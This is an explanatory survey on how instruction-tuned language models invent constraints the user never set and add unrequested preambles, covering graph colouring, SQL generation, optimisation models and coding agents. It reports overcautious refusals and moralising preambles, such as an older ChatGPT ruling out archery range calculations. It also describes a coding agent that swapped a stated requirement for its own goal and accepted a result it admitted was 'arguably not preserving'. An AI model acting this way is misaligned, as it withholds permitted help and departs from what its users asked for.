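# Hallucinated constraints and unrequested preambles in the outputs of instruction-tuned language models

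## What counts as an added condition or an unrequested preamble

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer requests. They sometimes add a condition that the user never set, for example by giving a route for travellers on a budget when the question did not mention money. They also sometimes begin with text that doesn't help answer the question, such as a few sentences about a country's cuisine before naming its capital. Both faults are hard to distinguish from good service, because a useful assistant also has to supply much that the user left out.

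### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token in general text. The resulting base model makes a poor assistant. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. An instruction-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) write in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that base models tend to repeat a request, produce extra questions, add related context, or answer in a form that people do not like.

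Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) closes most of this gap. It is further training of a model to reproduce example answers to prompts, token by token. People write the examples, or another model generates them. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$, the training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right)$$

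Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. Each term is the penalty for one token, which is zero if the model gave probability 1 to the token that came next, about 0.7 at probability 0.5, and about 4.6 at probability 0.01. The sum gives a token in a greeting the same weight as the token that carries the answer, and it has no separate term for whether the prompt called for either.

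Pretraining applies the same loss to all tokens, whereas SFT usually applies it only to the answer. Engineers call this prompt masking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead a model to memorise prompts. But Raschka, who writes tutorials on machine learning, considers a loss over the full sequence reasonable for some purposes, such as training a dialogue model that must generate both sides of a conversation.

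In an exercise in the RLHF Book, readers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a small base model, the one-billion-parameter OLMo 2, on the No Robots dataset. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps, it answers the same prompts concisely and then stops.

Preference training usually follows SFT and uses judgements of which answer is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to those judgements and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The score applies to the whole answer, whereas SFT has a target for every token. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. A finished assistant has therefore been through several kinds of training, and its behaviour alone is not enough to tell which of them produced a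 given phrase.

### Conditions in the request and conditions in the answer

Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, supply a notation for the gap between what a user asked and what a model answered. They break a query $q$ into short statements, each of which expresses one requirement, and write $C(q)$ for the set of them. One of their queries asks for three European explorers who sailed round the globe before the 18th century and did not come from England or Portugal. Its set $C(q)$ contains a number, a continent, an occupation, a deed, a date and an exclusion. In the ideal case the model's answers depend on these constraints and nothing else:

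$$P_\theta(\cdot \mid q) = P_\theta(\cdot \mid C(q))$$

In practice, the model often acts on a different set, $\hat{C}(q)$, and the answer $y_h$ follows that set:

$$y_h \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid \hat{C}(q))$$

Hao and colleagues call the resulting deviation intent hallucination. A constraint in $C(q)$ but not in $\hat{C}(q)$ is an omission, meaning the model ignored something the user asked for. A hallucinated constraint is in $\hat{C}(q)$ but not in $C(q)$, meaning the answer states or obeys a condition that the prompt neither contains nor reasonably implies. An answer that swaps one condition for another has both faults. Hao and colleagues classify additions as "misinterpretation", a category that includes any response to parts of a query that do not exist.

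An observer can only infer $\hat{C}(q)$ from the answer, and $C(q)$ must cover everything the model received, including any system message, where a developer sets instructions that the user may never see. If a system message tells the model to talk like a pirate, the answer may baffle the user, but the model has not hallucinated that condition, because it is in the prompt.

$C(q)$ must also cover what the prompt implies, or every sensible guess would count as a fault. The companies that build assistants want them to read prompts generously. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, asks for attention to intent and context as well as literal wording. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, likewise reject the idea that helpfulness is "naive instruction-following". However, the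 same passage of the *Model Spec* says that the assistant may offer advice towards a user's larger goals but must not pursue them on its own in ways that the instructions neither state nor logically require.

A fluent and factually correct answer can still contain a hallucinated constraint. In one example from Hao and colleagues, the prompt asks for a summary of an article, but the article is missing. The model summarises an article anyway. Every statement in the summary may be true, so checking only the facts could miss the error. For this reason, their benchmark, FAITHQA, and their metric, CONSTRAINT SCORE, both test answers against the query.

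*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of hallucination in language models, similarly distinguishes factual hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the request. Its formal definition of faithfulness hallucinations covers answers that leave a requirement unmet, but not answers that meet every requirement and also follow one that the request didn't include.

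### Inference, default and invention

Most requests leave something open. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites work in linguistics that treats such gaps as a common feature of human language. In *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues call a prompt underspecified if it omits essential requirements, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". To measure how often models fill the gaps as a developer would wish, they collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), left some out of each prompt, and checked whether the answers met them anyway. In 41.1% of cases, a model satisfied an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as a warning about the weather.

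Models add a lot that their instructions don't state, and much of it is welcome. An added element can be a reasonable inference, a default or an invention, and a different test identifies each.

An inference has support in the prompt. The test is to identify the words that support the condition and ask whether it should be dropped if those words change. Yang and colleagues use the request "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July". The wording suggests a visitor from abroad, which supports a reminder about visas. If the trip were within the user's own country, the reminder would lose that support and should be dropped. Words that are only loosely related to the condition are not enough to support it.

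A choice is a default, rather than an added condition, if no answer could avoid it and the chosen value would suit an ordinary user. Every answer, for example, has to be in some language and have some length. OpenAI's guidance for ambiguous requests similarly tells the assistant to assume the goals and preferences of an average, reasonable person. In one of its examples, a user asks the assistant to book a trip to London, and the assistant lists its plans with the remark "I'll assume you prefer non-stop." The user had not mentioned stops, but every flight has some number of them, most travellers want none, and the assistant asks for corrections before it books anything.

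Both parts of the test matter. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) describes 599 queries from which the researchers removed a detail that a software tool needs. For example, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?" became "What is the weather?" A forecast must be for some place, so the choice is unavoidable, but no city is the ordinary choice. Unless the application supplies the user's location, the model should ask for a city, because any city it picks would be invented.

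An added condition is an invention if the prompt does not support it and it is not an acceptable default. The test is whether a user who fits the prompt but not the condition would get a worse answer because of it. For example, a beginner and an expert can both ask how to sort a list in Python. If the answer rules out the standard method because it is "too advanced", the expert gets a worse answer, so the condition that the user is a beginner is an invention.

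*PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for recovering a model's instructions from its internal activity, gives graders a more mechanical rule. The grader names the type of a claimed constraint (length, keyword, format, content or behaviour) and looks for any constraint of that type in the instructions, the prompt and the response. If there is none, the claim counts as hallucinated. The rule suits grading reports about instructions, but it is too lenient for judging answers. It would accept a limit of 100 words if the user had set one of 300. It would also accept a constraint found only in the response, which is the text being judged.

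Some cases remain unclear under any test. Yang and colleagues found that models often begin an answer with a high-level summary without being told to. Some developers want this summary even without asking for it, but it is padding for a user who wanted one fact. The requirements in the study were plausible rather than universal, because Yang and colleagues kept each one that at least one of three annotators thought important.

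### Spoken and silent constraints

Some hallucinated constraints appear in the text of the answer, as in "since you are a beginner". Others are unstated but still shape the answer, as when an explanation is simpler than the question called for or a list leaves out every expensive option. Hao and colleagues saw both forms when they removed one of several articles that a task required. Sometimes the model made up the missing article and continued as though the user had supplied it. Other times it made up the article but labeled it hypothetical. The model used material the user had not provided in both cases, but a user who reads the label can object.

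Silent constraints are harder to notice, and asking again may not expose them. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tests models on short Python programming tasks whose descriptions left out necessary detail, drawing ten programs from a model for each task. On average, disagreement among the programs was 2.79 times as high as for the original, complete descriptions. But on 50.3% to 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark and the model, all ten programs behaved identically, so a user comparing them would see no sign that the description allowed other readings. The shared reading is not necessarily an invented constraint, since it may be the one most people would choose, but the models often missed the intended reading even over repeated attempts.

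### Preambles and invented qualifications

An unrequested preamble is text before the answer that the user did not ask for and that does no part of the task. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) defines a "minimal sufficient answer" as the shortest reply that is accurate and clear and leaves an ordinary user needing nothing more. By that standard, any opening text that such an answer would not need is a preamble. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives an example. When a user asks for the capital of France, the assistant should name Paris. The faulty reply starts with France's location, history and cuisine, and names Paris only in its last sentence.

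A clarifying question or the correction of a false premise can be necessary before the answer, and then it does not count as a preamble. Reasoning is harder to classify, but reasoning that produces the answer is part of the task. For the question of how many piano tuners work in Chicago, OpenAI prefers the estimate first and the assumptions after it, but treats the reverse order as a minor issue. On hard problems, the 2025 text preferred reasoning first for models that cannot reason out of the user's sight, because a direct answer would more often be wrong.

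An invented qualification is a caveat, disclaimer or assumption about the user or the task that has no basis in the prompt, and it can appear anywhere in an answer. OpenAI's examples of what to avoid include saying that no solution fits everyone and reminding the user that the speaker is an AI. Whether a qualification is invented depends on the conversation as well as the wording. If a user who has said that they live in the United States asks whether all lives matter, OpenAI wants the assistant to say yes and add a note on the phrase's political use there. If a user asks in Korean without any such context, OpenAI wants the assistant to say yes and leave out the note.

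A preamble introduces a hallucinated constraint when it assumes something about the user and the rest of the answer depends on that assumption. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user on a video call asks for dinner recipes while wearing traditional dress. The faulty reply opens with "Based on your outfit" and suggests dishes from the culture that the clothes seem to indicate. The clothes are part of the input, but they are not evidence of what the user wants to eat. A weather report that begins by calling the day perfect for someone with the user's sense of style is also presumptuous, but its forecast is the same as it would be for anyone. Deleting the opening fixes the weather report, but the recipes would still be based on the user's clothes, and the reply would no longer show why they were chosen.

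### One prompt with four answers

The table lists four possible answers to the question "What is the best way to get from London to Paris?" and labels what each one adds.

| Answer | Added element | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A. "Take the Eurostar from St Pancras, which gets there in under two and a half hours. Bring your passport." | The cities are the ones in England and France | Inference from the pair of names |
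| | "Best" means quick and convenient | Default: the word needs some standard, and this one suits most travellers |
| | English, two sentences | Default |
| | Passport reminder | Inference from the border crossing |
| B. "Great question! As an AI, I have never made this journey. Take the Eurostar from St Pancras." | Praise for the question | Unrequested preamble |
| | Remark about being an AI | Unrequested preamble and invented qualification |
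| C. "Since you are on a tight budget, take the coach from Victoria, which takes about nine hours." | Opening clause about money | Unrequested preamble and invented qualification, which states a hallucinated constraint |
| | Coach instead of train | Result of the spoken constraint |
| D. "Take the coach from Victoria, which takes about nine hours." | Coach instead of train | Result of a silent hallucinated constraint, probably a low price |

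All four answers interpret the place names the same way, use the same language and are brief, so the table lists these features only once. B has the most obvious flaws but does the least harm, because it is a good answer without its first two sentences. D looks cleaner than C but is worse for the user, because it leaves out the explanation and still gives them the nine-hour journey. A fact-check would find no error in D, since the coach does leave from Victoria and takes about nine hours.

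The last row includes the word "probably" because the model could have recommended the coach for its low price or because it avoids the tunnel, and the answer does not show which. Putting the opposite condition into the prompt can help show which one the model acted on. If the model recommends the train when the user adds that money is no object, but still recommends the coach when the user is happy to go through the tunnel, price was very likely the hidden condition.

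## Cases in which models add conditions to a task

The best measurements of hallucinated constraints come from graph colouring, a logic puzzle that states all its rules. Any further rule in the answer is an addition, and a computer can check whether it changed the result. With an open question, such as the best way to Paris, an observer can only guess which condition produced the answer. Language models also add conditions when they write database queries or optimisation models and when they work as coding agents, but most studies in those fields count these additions together with other errors.

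### Invented edges in graph colouring

A graph consists of points (vertices) and edges that each join two vertices. The puzzle is to give every vertex one of a few colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Each edge is therefore a constraint, and a prompt that lists all the edges contains the full set of constraints $C(q)$.

Take four vertices, numbered 0 to 3, three colours, and the edges (0,1), (0,2), (0,3), (1,2) and (1,3). Vertices 0 and 1 share an edge, so they need different colours, say red and green. Vertex 2 has edges to both, which leaves only blue. Vertex 3 also has edges to both, so it must be blue too. No edge joins 2 and 3, so the colouring is valid. Now suppose that a model reasons as if the list also contained (2,3):

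$$\hat{C}(q) = C(q) \cup \{\text{vertices 2 and 3 have different colours}\}$$

With the added condition, vertices 2 and 3 must both be blue and also have different colours, so the model answers that no colouring exists. The deduction is valid, but the original puzzle did not include that condition.

If a model invents an edge in a graph-colouring problem but otherwise reasons correctly, its only possible error is to say that no valid colouring exists when one does. Any colouring it finds is still valid, because it satisfies all the listed edges as well as the invented one. A model that forgets an edge may instead give connected vertices the same colour, or offer a "solution" for a graph that has none. The type of error is therefore a clue to whether a model added constraints or dropped them.

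Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) gave such puzzles to six reasoning models in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before they answer. The six were OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. The researchers ran o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort and Grok at two. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have since outperformed them.

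In the main problem set, the models had to colour 500 eight-vertex graphs with four colours. The graphs have between 14 and 23 of the 28 possible edges, with 50 random graphs for each edge count, and 306 of the 500 have a valid colouring. Every problem came in two wordings. The Math wording lists numbered vertices and their edges. The Friends wording describes eight people, from Alice to Heather, who are going to a party and don't want to wear the same colour shirt as a friend. Each model received each problem five times in each wording, for a total of 2,500 answers per model per wording.

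Claude 3.7 Sonnet was wrong on more than 10% of the colourable problems in the Math wording and more than 20% in the Friends wording. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok made no errors in Math, and two and five respectively in Friends. For every model except Grok at high effort, most errors were false claims that a colourable graph was impossible to colour. Grok's five errors were three clashing colourings and two false claims of impossibility. On 63 much easier puzzles, with four vertices and two colours, no model was wrong more than about 2% of the time.

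Heyman and Zylberberg wrote programs to test whether invented edges explained the models' false claims of impossibility. The programs search a model's text for statements about edges and compare them with the prompt. Heyman and Zylberberg then reviewed the apparent false statements by hand and discarded the false alarms. The resulting rates are approximate lower bounds because the review does not recover invented edges that the programs missed. The chains of thought of OpenAI's models and Gemini are hidden, so for Gemini and for o3-mini at high effort the search covered only the explanations that came with false "impossible" answers. The explanations from o1-mini and the lower settings of o3-mini had too little detail to use.

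Every model whose text the researchers could search invented edges in at least some answers. The researchers checked whether each false answer of "impossible" would have been right if the invented edges had existed. This was true in 33 of 39 cases for DeepSeek-R1 in the Math wording and in 15 of 16 for Gemini in the Friends wording. It was true in only 17 of 143 cases for Grok at low effort in the Math wording, so most of Grok's errors either had another cause or came from invented edges that didn't appear in the text.

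In one of the prompts that the researchers print, a single false edge would make a solvable graph-colouring problem impossible. The graph has 21 edges and can be coloured with four colours, provided that vertices 5 and 7 share one. Among vertices 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7, every possible edge is present except (5,7). Adding it would connect all five vertices to one another, so they would need five colours.

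Many invented edges did no such damage, because some appeared in graphs that were already impossible to colour and others left the graph colourable. In many answers, the model corrected the mistake before finishing.

### Testing whether the invented edges cause the errors

A false edge in the text does not prove that the edge caused the answer. A chain of thought may not reflect how a model reached its result, and an explanation written afterwards is even weaker evidence. A model could reach the answer "impossible" for another reason and then produce a false edge to justify it. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore designed a test that uses only the final answers.

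The test relies on the models' tendency to invent some edges more often than others. In the Math wording, the most common invented edge was generally (6,7), which joins the two highest-numbered vertices, followed by (5,6) and (5,7). In the Friends wording, it was a friendship between George and Heather, the last two names on the list. The graphs were random and their missing edges were spread about evenly, so the problems do not explain this tendency.

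They then built two further sets of 400 graphs each, with 20 to 23 edges, all of them colourable. In the high-edge-count set, every graph has at least one missing edge that would make it uncolourable if added. In the adversarial set, (6,7) is always such an edge. If models tend to reason as though (6,7) existed, they should do worst on the adversarial set. For almost all models and both wordings, the error rate rose from the original problems to the high-edge-count set, and again to the adversarial set. The pattern was less clear only where a model made few errors of any kind.

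The second rise is stronger evidence of an invented edge than the first, because both new sets have the same numbers of edges. Another possible explanation is a tendency to give the last two vertices different colours, which would also raise the error rate because vertices 6 and 7 must share a colour in every valid colouring of an adversarial graph. That tendency would also be a silent constraint. The text of the answers also supports the invented-edge explanation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Grok at low effort, invented edges explained few of the false "impossible" answers on the original problems, but the share grew greatly across the two new sets.

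A rival explanation, that models make these errors because they search poorly, has lost its main support. The same two researchers had inferred it in an earlier study, where they found more errors on problems that are hard to colour one vertex at a time without going back. But graphs with more edges also produce more errors, and that study had mixed graphs with different numbers of edges. When the researchers tested o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on 711 new problems and compared only graphs with equal numbers of edges, the models made fewer errors on the problems that should have needed more search. The researchers could not explain this reversal.

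The two strongest configurations, o3-mini and Grok at high effort, made more errors on harder puzzles. On 500 graphs with twelve vertices and six colours, their error rates were at most a few per cent, but well above their rates on eight-vertex graphs. The most frequently invented edge was again the one between the last two vertices, now (10,11). Most of the false "impossible" answers contained invented edges that would have made the answer correct if they had been real. The exception was Grok in the Math wording, where 9 of 24 false answers contained such edges.

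The study shows that the behaviour exists and gives good reason to think that it causes wrong answers. It does not show that supervised fine-tuning causes the behaviour, because the models had been through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning and the researchers did not test any of them at an earlier stage of training. The researchers suggest that one possible cause is that the models confuse the prompt with their own reasoning text. They tested only one type of problem, though they expect the same weakness to affect others.

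Language models invented edges in graph-colouring problems before reasoning models appeared. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked GPT-4 to check 500 proposed colourings and either confirm each one or name any joined vertices that shared a colour. They counted 256 cases of invented edges, in which GPT-4 typically claimed that an edge joined two vertices of the same colour. It rejected 113 of the 118 correct colourings. When GPT-4 revised its own solutions to 100 graphs in response to such criticism, the share of correct solutions fell from 16% to 2%.

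### Missing inputs and missing premises

In graph colouring, the model adds to a complete prompt. Other tests leave something out of the prompt and check whether the model proceeds as if it were there. The largest is FAITHQA, a benchmark by Hao and colleagues with 20,068 queries. About 5,000 of them test whether models ignore stated requirements. In the other 15,068, the task needs several texts and one is missing. Some ask the model to judge how well a response answers a query based on an article, but omit the query, the response or the article. The rest ask how three news articles are related, or ask for a summary and comparison of them, but supply only two. A model should point out the gap and either ask for the missing text or decline the task.

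To limit costs, the researchers tested seven models on 150 randomly sampled questions for each category and difficulty level. The table gives the "Perfect" rate, which is the share of answers with the top mark on their automatic metric, CONSTRAINT SCORE, for tasks with a missing text.

| Model | Judging a response | Relating three articles | Summarising three articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9% | 12% | 6% |
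| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 14% | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7% | 7% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 15% | 9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 22% | 8% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 22% | 11% |

No model exceeded 29%, whereas the best result on the tasks about ignored requirements was 60%. Mistral 7B was the weakest model on those tasks but had the highest rate on both article tasks, so noticing a gap seems to be a different skill from following a long list of requirements.

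Some of the remaining answers invented nothing. An answer could lose marks for failing to say that only two articles were present, and Hao and colleagues label this fault separately from making up a third article in their detailed results. Sometimes the models changed the task instead, dropping one condition and adding another. Asked to judge how well a response answered a query that was missing, a model might judge how well the response summarised the article. These rates are now out of date, as the models are from 2024 and the researchers tested no reasoning models.

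Training in reasoning does not clearly solve the problem. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites two studies in which reasoning models had trouble recognising unanswerable questions, and reports that models without such training had this trouble less often.

More recent work applies the same idea to single facts. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) defines a missing-premise problem as one that looks complete but lacks at least one premise needed for a unique answer. Its benchmark has 274 such problems, checked by people, and accepts three kinds of reply. The model can ask for the premise, give an answer that depends on it ("if the price is $p$, the total is $14p$"), or decline to answer. All three show that a premise is missing. If the model instead chose a value for $p$ without saying so, that value would be a hallucinated constraint.

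*RealFin* (2026) takes multiple-choice finance questions and removes a premise needed to determine the answer. It also replaces the originally correct option with "None of the above", which is now the right choice. Models frequently picked a specific option anyway. *RealFin* interprets this as filling the gap with a default assumption. That is plausible, but the selected option does not show which assumption the model made, or whether it guessed.

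Models sometimes notice that a problem lacks information needed to answer it. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a problem about a person named Jones selling items doesn't give their price. Asked for the total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", the model replied that the total could not be determined. When the question instead included a price of $3 per item, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered 42 without mentioning that the original problem gave no price.

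The user's question contains the price in this second version, so the price is not a hallucinated constraint in the sense used here. A model can reasonably take "given that" as an instruction to assume something. In other answers, the model added a false attribution to the source passage by introducing a planted premise with the words "The passage states". The calculation would be the same without the attribution, but a reader would now believe that the source supports the premise.

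### Extra filters in database queries

Many companies use language models to turn plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The conditions in an SQL query are explicit, usually in a WHERE clause, so anyone who can read SQL can easily see an added one. But the person who asked the question often sees only the result. If someone asks how many customers live in Berlin and the model also filters for active accounts, the database returns too low a number and reports no error.

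*NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has a separate label, "explicit condition redundancy", for conditions that the question does not mention. The benchmark contains 2,018 queries, 999 of which have errors in meaning. The queries came from three systems, including an agent built on GPT-4o. Two doctoral students labelled the errors independently, then settled disagreements with a third expert.

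The researchers then asked six models to name the types of error in the faulty queries. The models named an added condition in 10% to 31% of the queries that had one, and a missing condition in 36% to 71%. A missing condition may be easier to spot because it leaves words in the question that nothing in the query matches. The smallest totals that fit the published percentages are 29 queries with an added condition and 118 with a missing one, so missing conditions were probably about four times as common.

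Here too, it can be hard to tell an added condition from an inferred one. One example in *NL2SQL-BUGs* asks for students' names and their grades in the Database course. The reference answer leaves out students who have no grade yet, and Liu and colleagues treat a query without this filter as an error because they consider the condition implied. A teacher who wants to see which students are still waiting for a grade would consider the same filter an added condition.

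Older systems also added unneeded conditions to database queries. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) reports 14, 16, 27 and 13 redundant WHERE clauses among the errors of four models. *SDE-SQL* (2025) describes a variant in which the model applies the same condition to several columns. If a question mentions Berlin, for example, the query might require both the city and the region to be "Berlin". Each filter matches some rows by itself, but there may be no row that matches both, in which case the query returns nothing.

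### Extra constraints in optimisation models

An optimisation model describes a decision mathematically, with quantities to choose, an objective to maximise or minimise, and constraints on the choice. When a language model writes one, researchers usually test it by solving it and comparing the best value with the known best value. This test can miss a constraint that the language model added.

Suppose a bakery has ten hours of work. A loaf takes one hour and earns 5 dollars, and a cake takes two hours and earns 8. The best plan is ten loaves, for 50 dollars. If a language model adds a rule that the bakery must make at least as many loaves as cakes, the best plan is still ten loaves, so testing the result doesn't reveal the error. But if a cake later earns 12 dollars, the best plan becomes five cakes, for 60 dollars. The added rule excludes that plan, and the best remaining plan is four loaves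 and three cakes, for 56 dollars.

In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often models misrepresent a problem but still get the correct optimal value. Thirteen models wrote mathematical formulations and code for 484 problems, and experts in the field labelled all 6,292 results. For some of the models, up to 31.1% of the results with the correct optimal value had this fault. The experts found errors in the constraints of 571 results, or about 9%.

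The figure of 571 covers added, missing and weakened constraints, such as "at most two" in place of "exactly two", because the labels for this set don't separate them. Li and colleagues therefore confirm that language models change the constraints of a problem and that the usual test can miss these changes, but leave open how often the changes are additions.

### Unstated premises in coding agents

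A coding agent is a language model that completes tasks in a software project by reading and editing files and running commands. It makes many decisions before it writes any code, and its chain of thought records some of the beliefs those decisions were based on.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, checked the claims made in 400 runs by four open-weight models, two of them released in August and September 2026. They used a language model to extract about 191 checkable claims per run and an agent to test each against the task description, the code and the documentation. They then verified samples by hand. Of the claims about what the task required, including those about compatibility, 5.5% were false, compared with 13.5% of the claims about how the existing code behaved.

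Wang and colleagues traced 127 of the 188 incorrect solutions to at least one false claim. To test the link, they replayed runs with the claim corrected just before the agent submitted its work, and in 89.0% of cases the agent then fixed the related defect. This is stronger evidence that false claims cause defects than the presence of a false claim in the text alone. However, the result covers false claims of every kind, and most of them concern the code rather than the request. The 5.5% includes requirements that an agent misread or narrowed, as well as any it added.

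*Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that added a condition to its task. The task concerned cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. If some fields fail to convert, a method named `refine` should accept new data and fix the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning those that had already converted. The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which is correct. But under that plan, a failed field with no new data would lose its original error message. In its reasoning, the agent treated keeping the message as a goal, though the task did not ask for it.

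To meet this goal, the agent merged all the old input with the new data, which meant that new data could overwrite fields that were already correct. In its reasoning, the agent described the result as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests, and the task counted as failed. A later version kept the error message and passed every test, which shows that the goal and the requirement were compatible.

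In this case an unstated condition replaced a stated one. Wang and Zhang list four types of reason that agents give for departing from a requirement. An agent may reinterpret the requirement, settle for a weaker version, see a conflict with another requirement, or assume that some of the situations it covers will never arise. The last is closest to a hallucinated constraint, because the agent limits the task to a range of inputs that nobody specified. Neither study reports how often models invent limits on time or context length.

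Asking an agent to look for its own mistakes does little to expose such premises, because it has already accepted them. In one run over 113 tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna, the agent solved 43.4% unaided and 44.2% when researchers asked it to review its plan for mistakes before writing code. The researchers then asked it to act as an adviser to the people who had written the task, report where it had concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, and then check each of those choices against the description. It solved 49.6% this way.

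## Preambles, disclaimers and invented qualifications: kinds, frequency and cost

Researchers can count preambles and disclaimers because they are visible in the output, whereas an added condition can stay hidden until a test fails. The results depend heavily on what is counted. In one study, fewer than 1% of medical answers from models released in 2025 carried a disclaimer. In another, 97% of answers told the patient to see a professional. Both figures can be right, because the first study's definition of a disclaimer excluded advice to see a doctor.

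### Kinds of unrequested text

The table gives an example of each common kind. Five come from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), an announcement that compares answers from two versions of ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant. The disclaimer is a typical one from *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a study in which chatbots interpreted X-rays of children's hips.

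| Kind | What the user asked for | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Help with calculations for long-distance archery | "Yes — I can help with that." |
| Restating the request | A short poem that makes an emotional impact | "Here's a compact poem with a quiet emotional punch" |
| Praise | Why the user can't find love in San Francisco | "including smart, attractive, socially capable people" |
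| Statement of what the model will not do | Help with calculations for long-distance archery | "I can't help with calculations or step-by-step guidance" |
| Disclaimer | What a child's hip X-ray shows | "As an AI, I cannot provide a medical diagnosis." |
| Assumption about feelings or purpose | Why the user can't find love in San Francisco | "you're not broken, and it's not just you" |

GPT-5.3 Instant praised the user indirectly by writing that such people also struggle with dating in the city, which implies that the user is one of them.

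Refusals and assumptions do the most harm when the rest of the answer depends on them, as in the recipes based on a user's clothes.

### What OpenAI changed in GPT-5.3 Instant

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, it wrote that users had found the previous version "overly cautious or preachy". OpenAI's main example was a request for help with archery. GPT-5.2 Instant's reply opened with an agreement to help, but then ruled out any calculation aimed at hitting a real target, with the explanation that this could make a weapon more effective. It listed five alternatives, such as calculations with fictional numbers or a simulator for a game, before giving the first formula. It ended with a question about whether the request was for a game, a story, physics or real archery, and a promise of "a safe version" in any case.

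OpenAI describes this as a lengthy preamble to an eventual answer, but the restriction stated in the preamble also shaped the rest of the older reply, which contains general formulas and no range for an actual bow. The user had not mentioned hitting anything, so the restriction was a hallucinated constraint in the sense used here. Deleting the preamble would not have supplied the missing range. GPT-5.3 Instant used an arrow speed of 300 feet per second, calculated a maximum range of about 845 metres without air resistance, and put the realistic range at 200 to 350 metres.

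The second example is the question about love in San Francisco. GPT-5.2 Instant opened with "First of all — you're not broken", although the user had asked about dating and had not expressed any such fear. OpenAI writes that the new version goes straight to the answer without this reassurance, but the answer it prints still contains some reassurance. In the first sentence, the trouble is described as not usually a sign of "something wrong" with people, and a later heading is "You might not be the problem".

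The newer answer also makes two claims about the user that have no basis in the question. It describes what the user "tends" to want in relationships and says, "You're actually moving to New York soon". Both claims may be true, since ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, but OpenAI does not explain where they came from. If the model made them up, they are worse than the sentence OpenAI removed, because the move to New York is part of the advice.

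OpenAI says the update brings fewer unnecessary refusals, fewer "overly defensive or moralizing preambles", and fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." It gives percentages for the drop in factual errors but none for preambles or caveats, so the evidence for this part of the update is a few examples that the company chose.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports the model's safety tests, including HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations that OpenAI grades against criteria written for each one. The average answer lengthened slightly, from 2,101 to 2,140 characters. The model's score for expressing uncertainty that no further information could remove rose by 4.0 points, so a model can drop needless caveats and still improve at necessary ones. Its score for asking for context before referring the user to a professional fell by 10.1 points. OpenAI does not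 attribute either change in score to the new style.

Later updates reduced other surplus text. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update on 16 March cut back on teasers such as "If you want…", which usually end an answer, and one on 28 May made overly long replies from GPT-5.5 Instant less common. In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its *Model Spec*, so it still wants its models to state some limits. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic likewise asks for honesty about uncertainty but lists needless caveats among the failures of an over-cautious assistant.

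### Extra text in machine translation

Translation is a good task for measuring surplus text because the expected output is clear. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines translations by eight general-purpose models from the 2024 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation contest. The models translated into Chinese, German, Russian, Ukrainian, Japanese, Czech, Spanish and Hindi. Each prompt showed the expected format through three sample requests, each answered with a plain translation.

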